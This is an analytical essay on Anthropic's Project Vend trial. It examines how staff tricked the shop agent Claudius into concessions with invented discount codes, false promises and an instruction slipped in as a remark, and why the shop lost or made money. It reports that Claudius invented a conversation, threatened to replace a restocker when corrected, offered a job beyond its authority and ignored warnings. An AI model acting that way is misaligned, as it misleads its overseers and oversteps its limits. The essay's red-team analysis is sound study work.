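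A second check is useful to the extent that it fails in different cases from the first. If two checkers each wrongly approve 30% of bad requests, 9% get past both when their mistakes are independent, and 30% when their mistakes are identical. Seymour's approval rate does not directly measure how much the two agents' mistakes overlapped, because nobody has said how many of the requests were bad. But Anthropic thought that the agents shared many blind spots, and it had more success with a procedure that required Claudius to research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting either. Prices went up and waits got longer, but the quotes were more realistic.

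### Customers, training and missing checks

The staff tricks worked because of three things: customers who pushed, a model that tended to say yes, and a shop with few checks to stop a bad deal. It is tempting to ask how much of the loss each one caused, but they multiply rather than add. The expected loss per request from undeserved concessions is roughly

share of requests that push for one × chance that the model agrees × chance that no check stops it × average cost

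Suppose that 20% of requests push for an undeserved concession, the model agrees to half of them, no check stops any, and each concession costs the shop $8. The shop then loses an average of 80 cents per request. Halving the share of such requests, the model's rate of agreement, the share of concessions that get past the checks, or the cost of each concession would halve the loss, and reducing any of them to zero would eliminate it. Since the whole loss depends on both the customers and the model, it is more useful to ask which factors would differ in another shop than which one to blame. The customers would differ, but the model and the checks would stay the same unless somebody changed them.

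There is plenty of evidence that customers pushed the agent. Graham told CBS News, laughing, that the shop "kept getting scammed by our employees". But there is no comparison group, such as a few hundred requests to the same agent in the same month from people who did not work for an AI company.

The usual explanation for the model's agreeableness is its training. In June 2025, Anthropic "speculated" that training Claude as a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to agree to requests immediately. In December it suspected that helpfulness was also behind many of the remaining problems, because the agents made business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. Petersson said on Latent Space that when somebody asks a helpful assistant for something free, the helpful answer is yes. He hypothesized that the chief executive agent became lenient for the same reason, since both agents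 were still helpful assistants "deep down" and hours of talking to each other brought that out.

The hypothesis that training made Claudius too eager to please is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it by putting a model with different training in the same shop. It also does not explain all of Claudius's mistakes. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online in the US for $15, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. An agent that was merely too eager to please would have ordered the drink, satisfying the customer and making a large profit. Some of Claudius's trouble was therefore probably poor business judgment.

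Claudius also refused some requests. Staff asked it for methamphetamine and Everclear, a very strong grain alcohol. One employee wanted broadswords and flails, and Claudius answered that medieval weapons were not suitable for a vending machine. Anthropic says Claudius turned down orders for sensitive items and attempts to get instructions for making harmful substances.

These refusals show that the model could say no to people who worked at Anthropic, which narrows the explanation for its weakness somewhat. AI companies put a lot of effort into training models to refuse dangerous requests, but nobody had trained this one to protect a shop's margins, and asking for 25% off a chocolate bar does not look dangerous. The refusals are weaker evidence that the model was secure, because Anthropic does not say how many attempts people made, and the requests that reporters describe were blunt and mostly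 jokes. A model that refuses these requests might still give in to a patient person with a more convincing story.

Missing checks are the explanation with the clearest evidence, because results improved after Anthropic added some, although it changed other things as well. The new checks included compulsory research, a record of what each item had cost, and links for collecting payment in advance. Collecting payment in advance made it harder for a customer to request something expensive and then refuse to pay full price. In phase one, the human checks had mostly covered purchasing. People at Andon saw what Claudius ordered from wholesalers, but nobody had to approve the prices it charged customers.

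Fairly ordinary checks would have caught most of the tricks. None of the checks in this table requires the model to be better at judging people.

| Trick | What the customer needed | A check that could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| "He got a code, so I should too" | Knowing that a colleague had a code | A fixed rule about who qualifies |
| A false claim of an earlier promise | A lie | A record of past quotes |
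| An invented discount code | A made-up word | A list of valid codes at the checkout |
| A claim to be an influencer | A made-up status | A rule that rewards only new customers |
| Gold bars below market value | The current price of gold | A live price and a minimum margin |
| A compulsory emoji or sign-off | A guess that the agent would adopt the habit | Standing instructions only from the operator |
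| Thousands of invented votes | A made-up endorsement | One vote per staff account |

Hardly any of this needed technical knowledge. Familiarity with language models would help most with the sign-off, where it is useful to know that a model may treat a customer's remark as an instruction. It would also help someone trying to extract a recipe for a harmful substance, but the agent did not fail there. Anyone who could haggle or lie in writing could have done the rest. Neither of Anthropic's reports describes staff using more technical methods, such as hiding text in a web page for the agent to read. The Wall Street Journal reporters who later took over the testing were not language model developers, and they also got free goods.

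The employees differed from other customers mainly in expecting that asking would work. Most people do not try to bargain with a vending machine, and many would feel silly telling one that they were a legal influencer. Anthropic's staff knew that Claudius might well give in and that nobody would mind if they tried. Office workers elsewhere could easily learn this too, since they would only need to see one colleague get something for free.

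### Staff as stand-ins for real adversaries

Andon Labs and Anthropic both defend the staff's behaviour as useful testing. According to Andon's *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), one advantage of placing its systems at AI laboratories and technology companies is that so many people there want to fool the agents or jailbreak them, meaning talk them out of their restrictions. Each shop usually got several such attempts a day. Anthropic says much the same about the tricks in phase two.

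The defence is mostly right that staff are good at finding weaknesses. They tried a wide variety of approaches, came back after a refusal, and cost nothing to recruit. At least one of them, the person behind the $200 trick, worked on a team that tests models professionally. The company could also read every message afterwards and ask the sender what they had been trying to do. Claudius's willingness to accept an invented promise was a real weakness, whatever the motives of the staff who found it.

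Staff tests are a weaker guide to how often a shop would lose money and how much. Staff picked tricks that would amuse their colleagues, so the known cases include a rigged election and many orders for heavy metal objects. A fraudster would have little use for either and might prefer a small, unremarkable refund that works every week.

Small weaknesses matter more at scale. Suppose a false refund claim is worth $5 and works 2% of the time, so each attempt brings in 10 cents on average. A person who spends a minute on each attempt earns only $6 an hour. A program that can send a claim for one cent makes an average profit of 9 cents per attempt, or $900 from 10,000 attempts. Staff writing claims by hand during their working day would probably never show that this weakness was worth exploiting.

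Employees were also identifiable, since they wrote from workplace accounts, often where colleagues could see them. They presumably did not want to be known as actual thieves, which limited what they would try, and their visibility made their tricks easy to notice. Andon has a reasoning model search the agents' records for misbehaviour, but Backlund admitted on Latent Space that the company was probably still missing some things. The company is more likely to miss a customer who quietly gets one undeserved refund a month than a joke that spreads through the office.

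Staff hardly tested some kinds of attack. In phase one, Andon played the wholesalers, so no dishonest supplier could send Claudius a false invoice. None of the published reports mentions stolen payment cards or customers who opened hundreds of fake accounts, and an employee would have had no sensible reason to try either.

In other respects, staff probably made the shop look more vulnerable than it would be elsewhere. Several attempts a day is a lot for a shop with one refrigerator. Employees' claims could also be more believable, since a colleague really might have been promised a discount or be speaking for a whole department. Claudius would have had more reason to doubt a stranger who said the same things, though it may well not have noticed the difference.

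## What staff knew about the trial and how their interest faded

Nearly everyone who dealt with Claudius worked for the company behind the shop and knew it was an experiment. Their beliefs about what the experimenters wanted or expected could have changed how they behaved, which is known as a *demand effect*. Researchers usually worry about demand effects when they are studying people. Project Vend studied the agent, and the customers were part of the test, so a demand effect among them would have made the test harder or easier without changing the agent.

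### How awareness of a study changes behaviour

Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, used the term "demand characteristics" for all the cues that let participants guess what an experimenter hopes to find. These include campus rumours, the invitation, the room and the procedure. Orne thought that most volunteers want the study to succeed and try to be a "good subject", largely without realising it.

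An experimenter asked some acquaintances to do five push-ups. Those asked as a favour typically answered "Why?", while those who had agreed to take part in an experiment typically answered "Where?" Orne's team also gave people a stack of about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, and told them to keep working until the experimenter came back. After five and a half hours, the experimenter gave up. In another version, people had to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next, and they still carried on for hours. They later described the task as an endurance test or something similar. Each group had only three or four people, so these results are only illustrative.

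Orne added that the effect of the cues depends on the participants, since an experiment whose purpose is obvious to psychology students may puzzle soldiers. He also suspected that cues work best when they are clear but not blatant, because people who know exactly what the experimenter expects may overcorrect to avoid biasing the result. An Anthropic employee who hoped Claude would do well might therefore have tested it harder.

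The Hawthorne lighting experiments are the most famous example of people changing because someone is studying them, but the evidence is much weaker than its reputation. Between 1924 and 1927, engineers varied the lighting at Western Electric's Hawthorne plant near Chicago. Textbooks later claimed that output rose after every change, even when the light got dimmer. In *Was there Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, Levitt and List (2009) found no such pattern in the original data, which most experts thought had been destroyed. The engineers always changed the lighting on a Monday. Output jumped on those Mondays, but it jumped just as much on Mondays when the lighting stayed the same, because Saturday output was always very low.

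Levitt and List found that output was 3% to 4% higher while experiments were running than before they began, but this difference disappeared when they added finer controls for the room and the month. Workers also responded slightly more to lamplight, which they knew the experimenters controlled, than to daylight, but a typical change in lamplight moved output by less than 1%. People's awareness of a study is therefore not enough to show that it changed their behaviour much.

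A method from de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, puts limits on the size of the effect. Let *a* be what participants would do on average if they gave no thought to the experimenter's wishes. Nobody can observe *a* directly, so the researchers deliberately push people in both directions. They tell one randomly chosen group that they expect more of some action than usual, and another group that they expect less. If the two groups' average actions are a⁺ and a⁻, then

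a⁻ ≤ a ≤ a⁺

This works as long as most people go along with the message and the message is a stronger hint than any already in the study.

The researchers tested this in seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants and 11 standard tasks. They nudged two groups in opposite directions, using either a weak message that stated what they expected people to do or a strong one that began "You will do us a favor if you". The gap between the groups averaged 0.13 standard deviations (a measure of how much people differ from each other) with the weak message and 0.6 with the strong one. In a task where people divided money with someone else, those nudged to give less gave 17% less than those nudged to give more when the message was weak, and 42% less when it was strong.

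The limits can also show whether a finding holds when people's wish to please is taken into account. In one task, people pressed two keys in turn for ten minutes, and some earned a cent for every 100 points. With the weak messages, the limits on the effect of this pay on effort were 0.67 and 0.75 standard deviations. With the strong messages, they were 0.23 and 1.21, so pay raised effort even on the more cautious assumption about how much people wanted to please.

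De Quidt and colleagues concluded that demand effects in typical experiments are probably modest. The World Bank blog post *more experimenter demand effects* raises a fair objection to applying this in the field. The online participants played for trivial sums, never met the researchers and had no reason to expect to deal with them again. Claudius's customers mostly had little money at stake too, but they worked alongside some of the experimenters and used the shop for months, so the 0.13 figure is a poor guide to how they behaved.

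The method also might not work on the staff. When de Quidt and colleagues had people do a task twice, the second time with a strong message, about 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% did not change and 5% did the opposite. The limits still hold if a few people do the opposite, but not if too many do. In an office where many people enjoy mischief, the share might well be higher than 5%, especially if the message asked them to stop haggling with a vending machine.

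### The shop as a field experiment

Harrison and List's *Field Experiments* (2004) sorts experiments by how closely they resemble ordinary life. The conventional laboratory study resembles it least. An artefactual field experiment keeps the laboratory-style task but uses a less standard group of people. Framed and natural field experiments both use realistic goods, tasks and stakes, but only participants in a framed experiment know that researchers are observing them.

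Project Vend is closest to a framed field experiment. Staff bought real products with their own money in a lunchroom they already used, but they knew about the trial and wrote to the agent on a chat service where others could read the messages. A host of Latent Space also remembered a security camera by the machine, there to make sure people paid. The label fits only loosely because nobody randomly assigned customers to different conditions. Anthropic called the project a "free-form experiment".

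Harrison and List name six things that determine an experiment's context: the participants, the information they bring, the goods, the task or trading rules, the stakes and the environment. The shop's goods and stakes were realistic, but its participants and their knowledge of language models were unusual. Its trading rules were also unusual, because ordinary vending machines do not negotiate. The environment was a real workplace, but some people there tested the shopkeeper's underlying model as part of their jobs.

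A realistic setting does not make up for unusual participants. *Types of experiments*, an online guide, describes a framed experiment at a sportscard show, where John List gave people a mug or a bar of chocolate and offered them a trade. Inexperienced consumers gave extra weight to losing what they already had, as prospect theory predicts, while people with a lot of market experience behaved more like the rational traders of standard economics. Both groups had the same goods and venue, so a researcher who studied only the experienced traders would have drawn the wrong conclusion about everyone else.

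In a natural field experiment, customers would not know they were being studied and so would not try to please or provoke an experimenter. De Quidt and colleagues therefore expect no demand effect. Anthropic could not have run such an experiment in its own lunchroom, where the shop's purpose was common knowledge.

### What staff may have wanted

Anthropic has not published a survey of its employees' reasons for dealing with Claudius. The only evidence of their motives is a few remarks by the company and what outsiders can infer from the tricks.

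| Possible motive | Evidence | Likely effect on the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Having fun | Documented: Anthropic says that the staff behind the phase two tricks were having fun | More strange requests |
| Making the agent misbehave | Documented: Anthropic says staff tried this as soon as they could chat with it | More failures |
| Making or saving money | Documented for the gold bars, likely for many discounts | Lower margins |
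| Helping the company find flaws | Partly documented: Anthropic says the tricks helped, but not that this was why people tried them | More varied failures |
| Entertaining colleagues | Inferred from the public channel and the choice of tricks | More memorable failures |
| Seeing the employer's model do well | Inferred from where they worked and from their corrections | Fewer failures, or harder tests by people trying to be fair |

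All documented accounts of the employees' motives come from Anthropic, their employer, which had some reason to present months of pranks as useful testing. An employee's Slack messages would be the same whether they rigged an election for a laugh or to expose a weakness.

It is also hard to say what staff thought the experimenters wanted. Anthropic develops Claude, so employees could reasonably assume that it would welcome a profitable shop. But the team behind the published reports is the Frontier Red Team, whose name suggests that it would also welcome a good attack. In the model that de Quidt and colleagues use, a participant who considers both wishes equally likely shows no demand effect.

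In an office split evenly between people who attack the agent and people who protect it, the two groups' effects would cancel out only if the protectors saved the shop as much money as the attackers cost it. Attackers can choose when to act and which product to target, while protectors can stop only the bad deals they happen to see.

### Colleagues who stepped in

Two episodes in phase two show staff protecting the agents. In the first, a product engineer asked Claudius about a contract for "a large amount of onions in January for a price locked in now." Seymour Cash called the idea brilliant and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions directly in January. The shop would then pay the engineer the difference if the price had risen, and the engineer would pay the shop if it had fallen.

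The shop would therefore have been betting on the price of onions without handling any onions. The suppliers Seymour had found charged roughly $0.50 to $0.80 a pound. The shop would have owed the engineer $60 at the higher price and been owed $60 at the lower one. Another employee told the agents about the Onion Futures Act of 1958, which according to Anthropic bans contracts of this kind. Seymour cancelled the plan and apologised for the "initial overreach".

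Anthropic does not report that either agent looked up the law before agreeing to the contract or before backing out. The agents seem to have believed the second employee as readily as they had gone along with the first. A prankster could perhaps have stopped a good deal in the same way by inventing a law, so the episode is better evidence of the second employee's knowledge than of the agents' ability to recognise good advice.

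The second episode began when a member of the education team claimed to have seen several people take items from the fridge without paying. Claudius asked which items were missing so that it could message the thieves and demand payment, although it had no way to identify them. It then offered the employee a job as its security officer at $10 an hour. A colleague pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone and that the pay was well below California's minimum wage. Claudius backed off, saying the job "would need CEO approval anyway". Seymour's approval may not have been much of a safeguard, since it usually approved Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers.

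Corrections had worked less well in phase one, when Claudius ignored the warning about free Coke Zero and soon resumed discounts after deciding to end them. Anthropic says Claudius also described a conversation with an Andon employee who did not exist. When a real Andon employee pointed this out, it threatened to find someone else to restock the shop. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that a language model cannot wear clothes or carry parcels, it tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security team.

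The two corrections that worked each stopped a single deal, while most of those that failed concerned a habit or a false belief. Perhaps a single deal is easier to stop because the agent doesn't need to remember the correction the next week. But both successes came in phase two, so the newer models may have been better at taking advice. Six anecdotes can't settle this, particularly since Anthropic chose which ones to tell and would have had little reason to include a colleague quietly correcting a price.

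The motives of the people who stepped in are unknown. They may have wanted to help the shop, protect their employer from embarrassment, or simply mention the Onion Futures Act.

Ordinary shoppers might not have corrected either error. They would have less reason to care whether the shop obeyed the law, and if each customer talked to the agent privately, nobody else would see the mistake. Suppose one reader in 500 knows the relevant law and would point out the mistake. With 300 independent readers, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.998^300, or about 45%. With a single reader, who may be the person who proposed the deal, it is 0.2%.

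Ordinary customers would also be less likely to propose an onion contract. The job offer is more worrying, because it followed a report of shoplifting, which any shop might receive. An estimate of how Claudius would do elsewhere has to remove the effects of both the staff's tricks and their help. The help is harder to find in the accounts, because they show the losses from successful tricks but not the mistakes that colleagues prevented.

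### When the novelty wore off

Anthropic reports that during phase two its staff began to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, largely because they had moved on to other tricks. Later, after many months, the internal red teaming slowed down. Anthropic thought the novelty might be wearing off, as having an AI-run business in the office had started to feel surprisingly normal. It therefore handed the agent to a newsroom for more testing. It gives no dates for either change and no count of attempts.

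The move to other tricks could have raised profits even if staff made as many attempts as before. A discount costs the shop money, but persuading Claudius to end its messages with an emoji does not. If staff replaced ten attempts to get a discount with ten attempts to get an emoji, the shop's accounts would improve even though the agent was under the same pressure.

Petersson told Lichtenberg that the shop had become "a bit boring" after six months, without saying who found it boring. He attributed this to the shop's success, which makes sense if a shopkeeper that turns down silly deals is less fun to test. But boredom could also have contributed to that success, because a shop has fewer disasters when nobody is trying to fool it. The two could reinforce each other, with each refusal making the next attempt a little less likely. In that case, a better model would be part of the reason customers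 became calmer.

Levitt and List concluded that the season probably explained changes in output at Hawthorne that, from the first year alone, could have been mistaken for a response to attention. That year, output rose to about 10% above its starting level during the experiments and slipped back after they stopped in April. It fell again the following summer in all three rooms, although two of them had not been part of an experiment for more than a year. Levitt and List could draw their conclusion only because someone had kept recording output in those two rooms. Project Vend's published profits have no similar comparison.

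The same problem can be written as an equation, adapted from one that de Quidt and colleagues use for comparing two treatments. Let D₁ and D₂ be the effects of the staff's special behaviour on weekly profit in phase one and phase two. Then

observed improvement = improvement without that behaviour + (D₂ − D₁)

If staff behavior had the same effect on profit in both phases, D₁ and D₂ would cancel. Suppose instead that a shop goes from losing $50 a week to making $100, while the weekly cost of pranks falls from $120 (D₁ = −$120) to $40 (D₂ = −$40). Profit rises by $150 a week, but $80 of that comes from the smaller cost of pranks. Without any pranks in either phase, profit would have risen by only $70.

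Calmer customers do not account for the whole $80, because a better agent also loses less to the same pranks. To separate the two effects, an analyst needs to know how often people tried to take advantage of the agent and how often it gave in. For example, Anthropic reported an 80% fall in discounts after Seymour Cash arrived. The number of discounts equals the number of requests multiplied by the share that the agents grant, so fewer requests, more refusals or both could have produced that fall.

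| Fall in requests for discounts | Fall in the share granted | Fall in discounts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| 60% | 50% | 80% |
| 80% | None | 80% |

The agents deserve all the credit if the first row is right, and possibly none if the last row is. Anthropic said its staff had begun to tire of asking, which makes the first row unlikely but does not help much in choosing among the others.

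The timing also makes these effects hard to separate. In one message, Seymour set targets for the third quarter, which suggests that it was at work by September 2025, about six months after the shop opened. The shop may therefore have gained its chief executive and newer models within a few months of customers getting bored. Backlund observed that newer models are better at not quoting prices that are too low. This plausibly explains some of the profit, and would do so even if the customers had never lost interest.

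The records that would help are fairly ordinary:

- the date of every request, who sent it and what it asked for;
- the agent's answer, and what any concession cost;
- the dates of all changes to the model, its instructions and its tools;
- sales and profits for each location separately.

Many of these records probably exist. Backlund told Latent Space that having everything in Slack makes the agents' activity much easier to follow, and joked that Andon uses it as a database.

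With these records, an analyst could separate the effect of a new model from that of fading interest, because a new model starts work on a particular day while people lose interest over weeks. If the share of discount requests that the agent granted fell sharply on the day of an upgrade, and the requests themselves had not changed, the model would be the likely cause. A slow decline in requests between upgrades would suggest that customers were losing interest. An analyst could also check whether employees who had just discovered the shop tried as many tricks as the first customers had. If they did, while the earlier customers had stopped, that would be good evidence of fading novelty.

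The later shops offer a similar comparison, because Anthropic opened them in New York and London after the San Francisco staff had spent some time with Claudius. If novelty drives the testing, each new office should have started with its own burst of tricks, even though the agent was by then more capable. Anthropic marks the openings on its profit chart but combines the profits from all locations, so any burst would be mixed with the results from San Francisco. Even with separate figures, the comparison would be imperfect, because employees in the other offices had asked for their own shops and had probably heard about the tungsten cubes.

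## What staff bought and what that did to the accounts

Tricks explain only part of the shop's results. Some of the staff's ordinary purchases also lost it money. Andon had planned for snacks, and Claudius's instructions allowed about 10 items per slot in the machine and about 30 of each product in storage, which suits canned drinks and chocolate bars. But staff used Slack to ask for much odder things.

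Some of these orders went well. When somebody asked for Chocomel, a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, Claudius quickly found two suppliers of Dutch goods, which Anthropic lists among the few things it did right. According to Lewis-Kraus, employees concluded that the shop was going to be fun. Success with unusual requests can also encourage customers to make harder ones.

### The tungsten cubes

An engineer asked, not very seriously, for a one-inch tungsten cube. Tungsten is about as dense as gold, so small pieces are surprisingly heavy. According to Vedomosti, a 1.5-inch cube weighs about a kilogram, and such cubes had been a fad among technology enthusiasts about four years earlier.

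The request started what Lewis-Kraus calls "near-universal demand" for products that Claudius categorized as "specialty metal items". Someone told him that cubes sat on almost all the desks on the floors he couldn't visit. Claudius quoted prices for the cubes without checking what they cost, then bought a large number and offered them for less than it had paid. The low price probably made the cubes more popular, which may have increased the loss further.

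Anthropic blames the cube purchases for the steepest fall in the shop's net value during phase one. Lewis-Kraus puts the fall at 17% in one day in April and describes an accidental fire sale. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* describes a chart on which the value falls after the cube purchases, recovers briefly, then drops sharply as Claudius tries to boost sales.

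These accounts may describe the same loss at different moments, depending on how the experimenters valued unsold stock. Suppose a shop worth $1,000 buys 17 cubes at $30 each and prices them at $20. If it values stock at cost, the purchase doesn't change its net value, but each sale lowers it by $10. If it values stock at the selling price, the purchase immediately lowers its net value by $170, or 17%. Anthropic does not say which method it used.

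The dollar amounts were small. AI Central's newsletter item *AI Runs the Store* says that the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800 over the month. These figures need some caution because Anthropic gives no dollar figures in the text of its report. If they are right, and the shop was never worth more than $1,000, the 17% fall cost at most $170, which could still be most of the month's loss.

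An agent that quotes prices without researching costs will also misprice snacks, but it will lose less on each one. Selling a snack that cost $3 for a third less than cost loses $1, while the same mistake on a cube that cost $30 loses $10. Staff made this existing weakness much more expensive by asking for high-priced goods whose cost Claudius had not checked. The lack of an inventory system showing what Claudius had paid also contributed to the losses in phase one.

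Taking advance orders through its "Custom Concierge" service could keep Claudius from getting stuck with cubes nobody wanted, but not from selling them at a loss. A shop that quotes $20 for a cube that costs $30 loses $10 even if the customer ordered it in advance. Claudius needed a reliable cost for each item before it could benefit much from knowing the demand.

In phase two, Clothius, the merchandise agent, made a profit on some types of cube. Anthropic says this became much easier once Andon bought a laser etching machine and could put logos on the cubes itself. The Decoder implies that the cubes in general became profitable, which is more than Anthropic claims. Etching probably also made the cubes easier to price well, because buyers can't look up the price of a cube with a particular logo online as they can for a plain one.

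The profit may also depend on who paid for the machine. Anthropic says that Andon bought it, but not whether the shop paid any of the cost. If etching added $15 of profit per cube and the machine cost $1,500, for example, the shop would have to sell 100 etched cubes to recover the cost. Tungsten was still a problem in the third quarter of 2025, when Seymour Cash told Claudius to monitor tungsten quotes "for urgent service recovery".

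### Goods with the company's name on them

Petersson told Latent Space that merchandise was among the biggest kinds of request by the time Andon created Clothius. The most popular custom product was an Anthropic-branded stress ball. Anthropic's report charts the 15 best-selling products and their profit margins, but its text gives no values. According to The Decoder's description of the chart, the stress ball ranked first, with a margin of over 40%, and branded hats sold moderately well at a loss of 50% each.

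The published information about individual products is thin:

| Product | Phase | What is known about the price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coke Zero | One | $3.00 a can, free in the next fridge | Claudius kept the price after a warning |
| Sumo Citrus, a mandarin variety | One | Raised from $2.50 to $2.95 | The only price rise in response to high demand |
| Irn-Bru, six-pack | One | Offer of $100, online price $15 | Claudius did not take the offer |
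| Tungsten cubes | One | Below cost | Steepest fall in net value |
| Tungsten cubes | Two | Not published | Profit on some types |
| Anthropic stress ball | Two | Margin above 40% | Most popular custom product |
| "Vendings and Stuff" hats | Two | Loss of about 50% | Moderate sales |

Anthropic says it isn't entirely sure why Claudius's business, "Vendings and Stuff", sold hats so cheaply. If the margins are shares of the price, a $10 ball earns $4 and a $10 hat loses $5, so the shop has to sell five balls to make up for four hats.

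The chart counts each product separately, so staff could have bought more food and drink than merchandise even though a stress ball ranked first. Ten kinds of drink, for example, could together far outsell the ball while each ranked below it. Anthropic combines profits from all products and locations, so outsiders can't tell whether snacks made money in phase two or merchandise profits covered their losses. The company joked that the shop could not yet reliably make a profit "on even the most in-demand items".

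The shop had a near-monopoly on branded goods. Lewis-Kraus reports that Anthropic, out of concern for security, bans almost all company merchandise, which employees at other technology firms tend to feel entitled to. Someone who wanted an Anthropic stress ball therefore had few other places to get one, and no competing shop could undercut the price. Staff at an insurance company might also like merchandise, but many employers give it away.

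The monopoly has a limit, because people rarely need a second stress ball. In a building of 1,000 people, a ball that appeals to 30% sells about 300 times, then mainly to new employees. A drink that only 5% buy once a week reaches 300 sales in six weeks and keeps selling. Opening shops in New York and London gave Claudius new groups of first-time buyers. According to The Decoder, the profit chart shows heavy weekly losses in April and May and steady profits from October to December. Three profitable months may be too few to show whether demand for merchandise would last.

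### Why the demand was so odd

The shop's location is part of the explanation. The neighbouring fridge had free Coke Zero, though its effect on Claudius's sales isn't documented. If 100 people a day want a Coke Zero and the free fridge has run out for two of them, Claudius can expect to sell about two cans. Claudius is left to sell mostly products the company doesn't give away. The Japanese cider that Lewis-Kraus saw and the Tim Tams (an Australian biscuit) that the shop sometimes had make more sense as stock than Coke Zero. A generous kitchen would have the same effect in any office, not just an AI company's.

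The shared joke is also documented, at least for the cubes, because Anthropic traces the metal orders to one light-hearted request. How the joke spread is less clear. People walking past a desk could see a cube and try to pick it up, and colleagues could also see requests in Slack. Both probably helped. Staff at many companies have running jokes, but theirs might involve products that are cheaper or easier to source.

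Neither Anthropic nor Andon has published what individual customers earned or spent, so the customers' spending power can only be inferred. The $100 offer for Irn-Bru suggests that at least one of them was willing to spend freely, and a novelty cube is easier to buy on a good salary. But Claudius sold cubes at a loss and gave at least one away, so cubes on many desks don't prove that their owners would have paid full price.

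It is well documented that merchandise was popular, but not that staff bought it out of loyalty. They may have bought stress balls because they were proud of their employer, because the company's ban made them scarce, or because a stress ball from an AI-run vending machine is a good souvenir. The motive matters for predicting sales at other offices, since pride might produce similar sales elsewhere, but scarcity would not if the employer gives its merchandise away.

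The ease of asking probably mattered most, since it made all the unusual orders possible. Anyone could type a request in Slack and Claudius would search for the item, whereas an ordinary vending machine sells only what it has in stock. The Slack channel and the resulting orders are documented, but nobody has compared the same office with and without the channel.

Orders from the Wall Street Journal's newsroom are some evidence that the channel has this effect on people who don't work in AI. Globes' *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד* ("This is what happened when an AI agent was put in charge of the office snack machine"), a Hebrew version of the newspaper's own report, says that Slack requests there ranged from Diet Dr Pepper and Doritos to hygiene products. Claudius also bought a live fish. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to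 Maximize Profits* adds several bottles of wine to the list. But Anthropic had invited the journalists to test the agent, so their orders are weak evidence of what people request when they have a chat channel and just want to buy something.

### The $100 offer

Unusual customers can also be unusually profitable. For the six-pack of Irn-Bru that one employee wanted, the difference between the offer and the online price was

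$100 − $15 = $85

before shipping and labour. If shipping had cost $20 and Andon's physical work $10, the profit would still have been $55. If AI Central's figures are right, the full $85 would have made up for about 40% of the month's loss. Selling cans of Coke Zero at a profit of $2 each, Claudius would have had to sell 43 of them to earn as much.

The offer may have been a test of whether Claudius could recognise an obvious bargain, and the employee might never have paid. Even so, the risk was small. If the shop spends $15 on cans that nobody else wants, and the buyer pays with probability q, the expected profit is

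q × $100 − $15

which is positive if q is above 15%. With the additional $30 for shipping and work, the threshold is 45%. Claudius could also have asked for payment first, since it already accepted payments by phone. Ordinary vending customers would hardly ever offer more than six times the online price, so this failure cost the shop money only because it had an exceptionally good customer.

Claudius raised the price of Sumo Citrus in response to demand, from $2.50 to $2.95, an increase of 18%. If each fruit cost the shop $2.00, this would have nearly doubled the profit on it, from 50 cents to 95 cents. Claudius apparently made only one such increase in the month, even though customers who write to the shop reveal far more about what they want, and sometimes what they'll pay, than customers who press a button.

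### What ordinary machines sell

Purchases from ordinary vending machines are much less unusual. *Lessons Learned From a Healthful Vending Pilot Program* reports sales in Delaware state office buildings from November 2011 to April 2012. At the northern site, people bought 1,457 drinks and 650 food items in 22 weeks, so drinks made up 69% of the items sold. The data are old and come from a state trial of healthier products, but they count actual purchases by office workers and visitors.

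The more recent *Sustainability aspects of food and drinks offered in vending machines* surveyed 30 machines at Slovenian universities and found a similar mix. Drinks made up 54% of the products on offer, chocolate and sweets 22%, biscuits 10%, and crisps and snacks 9%, though shares of sales may differ. The American vending industry also sells mainly snacks and soft drinks, according to the market research firm IBISWorld.

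Claudius's glass-fronted fridge may have more in common with newer self-service coolers, which can hold meals as well as snacks. *PicoCooler Vision 2025*, a VendingMarketWatch trade article promoting one such cooler, lists protein-rich items, chocolate chip cookies and king-sized Twix bars among the popular products. The article isn't neutral evidence, but even its more adventurous advice is to stock premium bottled drinks.

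People also use ordinary vending machines for reasons that would lead few of them to order a metal cube and wait for delivery. In *Consumption, Attitudes, and Trends of Vending Machine Foods at a University Campus*, a survey that included 937 vending machine users, about 30% of users said they bought mainly because they lacked time, another 30% because they were hungry or thirsty, and 24% to snack between meals. Over 91% bought water from the machines at least once a week.

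The office shop seems to have differed from an ordinary site more in what it sold than in how many items it sold. The Delaware site averaged 82 to 113 items a week, depending on the month, and Seymour's target of 100 a week is within that range. But Seymour also congratulated Claudius on taking $408.75 in one day. At $3 an item, that would mean 136 sales, more than the Delaware site averaged in a week during its best month. A few expensive special orders are a more likely explanation, though Anthropic does not break the figure down.

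Seymour's figures need checking in any case. In the same message, it reported $2,649.20 in revenue so far against a quarterly target of $15,000, which leaves a gap of $12,350.80. Seymour put the gap at $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low.

### The skills this demand tested

Becker (2025), in *Can AI run a successful vending business?*, judged Claudius by the standards of the vending trade and concluded that it had failed as a convenience service operator. Its mistakes were real, but many of its customers were mostly testing whether it could run a small special-order business, not looking for convenience. This meant finding a supplier for an unfamiliar product, working out the full cost, quoting a price, collecting the money and getting the right item to the right person. Claudius was good at finding suppliers from the start, but bad at quoting until Anthropic made it research prices before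 answering. Clothius's stress balls suggest that the agents could eventually take a custom product from design to sale at a profit, with humans doing the physical work.

The trial tested forecasting much less. At the northern Delaware site, an operator who expected each month's average weekly sales to match the previous month's would have been off by less than 14% every time. The harder job there is deciding how many of each drink and snack to load before the next visit. Claudius monitored its stock and reordered when products ran low, but that only requires reacting to past sales. It could not have predicted from those sales that an engineer was about to ask for tungsten, and it didn't need to, because staff could order in advance.

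The shop was also a weak test of pricing against competitors. Its nearest competitor gave Coke Zero away, so Claudius should have stopped selling it, but failed to make even this easy decision. Online shops provided some competition for special orders, because employees could look up a price before accepting a quote. But no other machine sold similar drinks for, say, 20 cents less, so Claudius never had to choose between matching a slightly lower price and accepting fewer sales.

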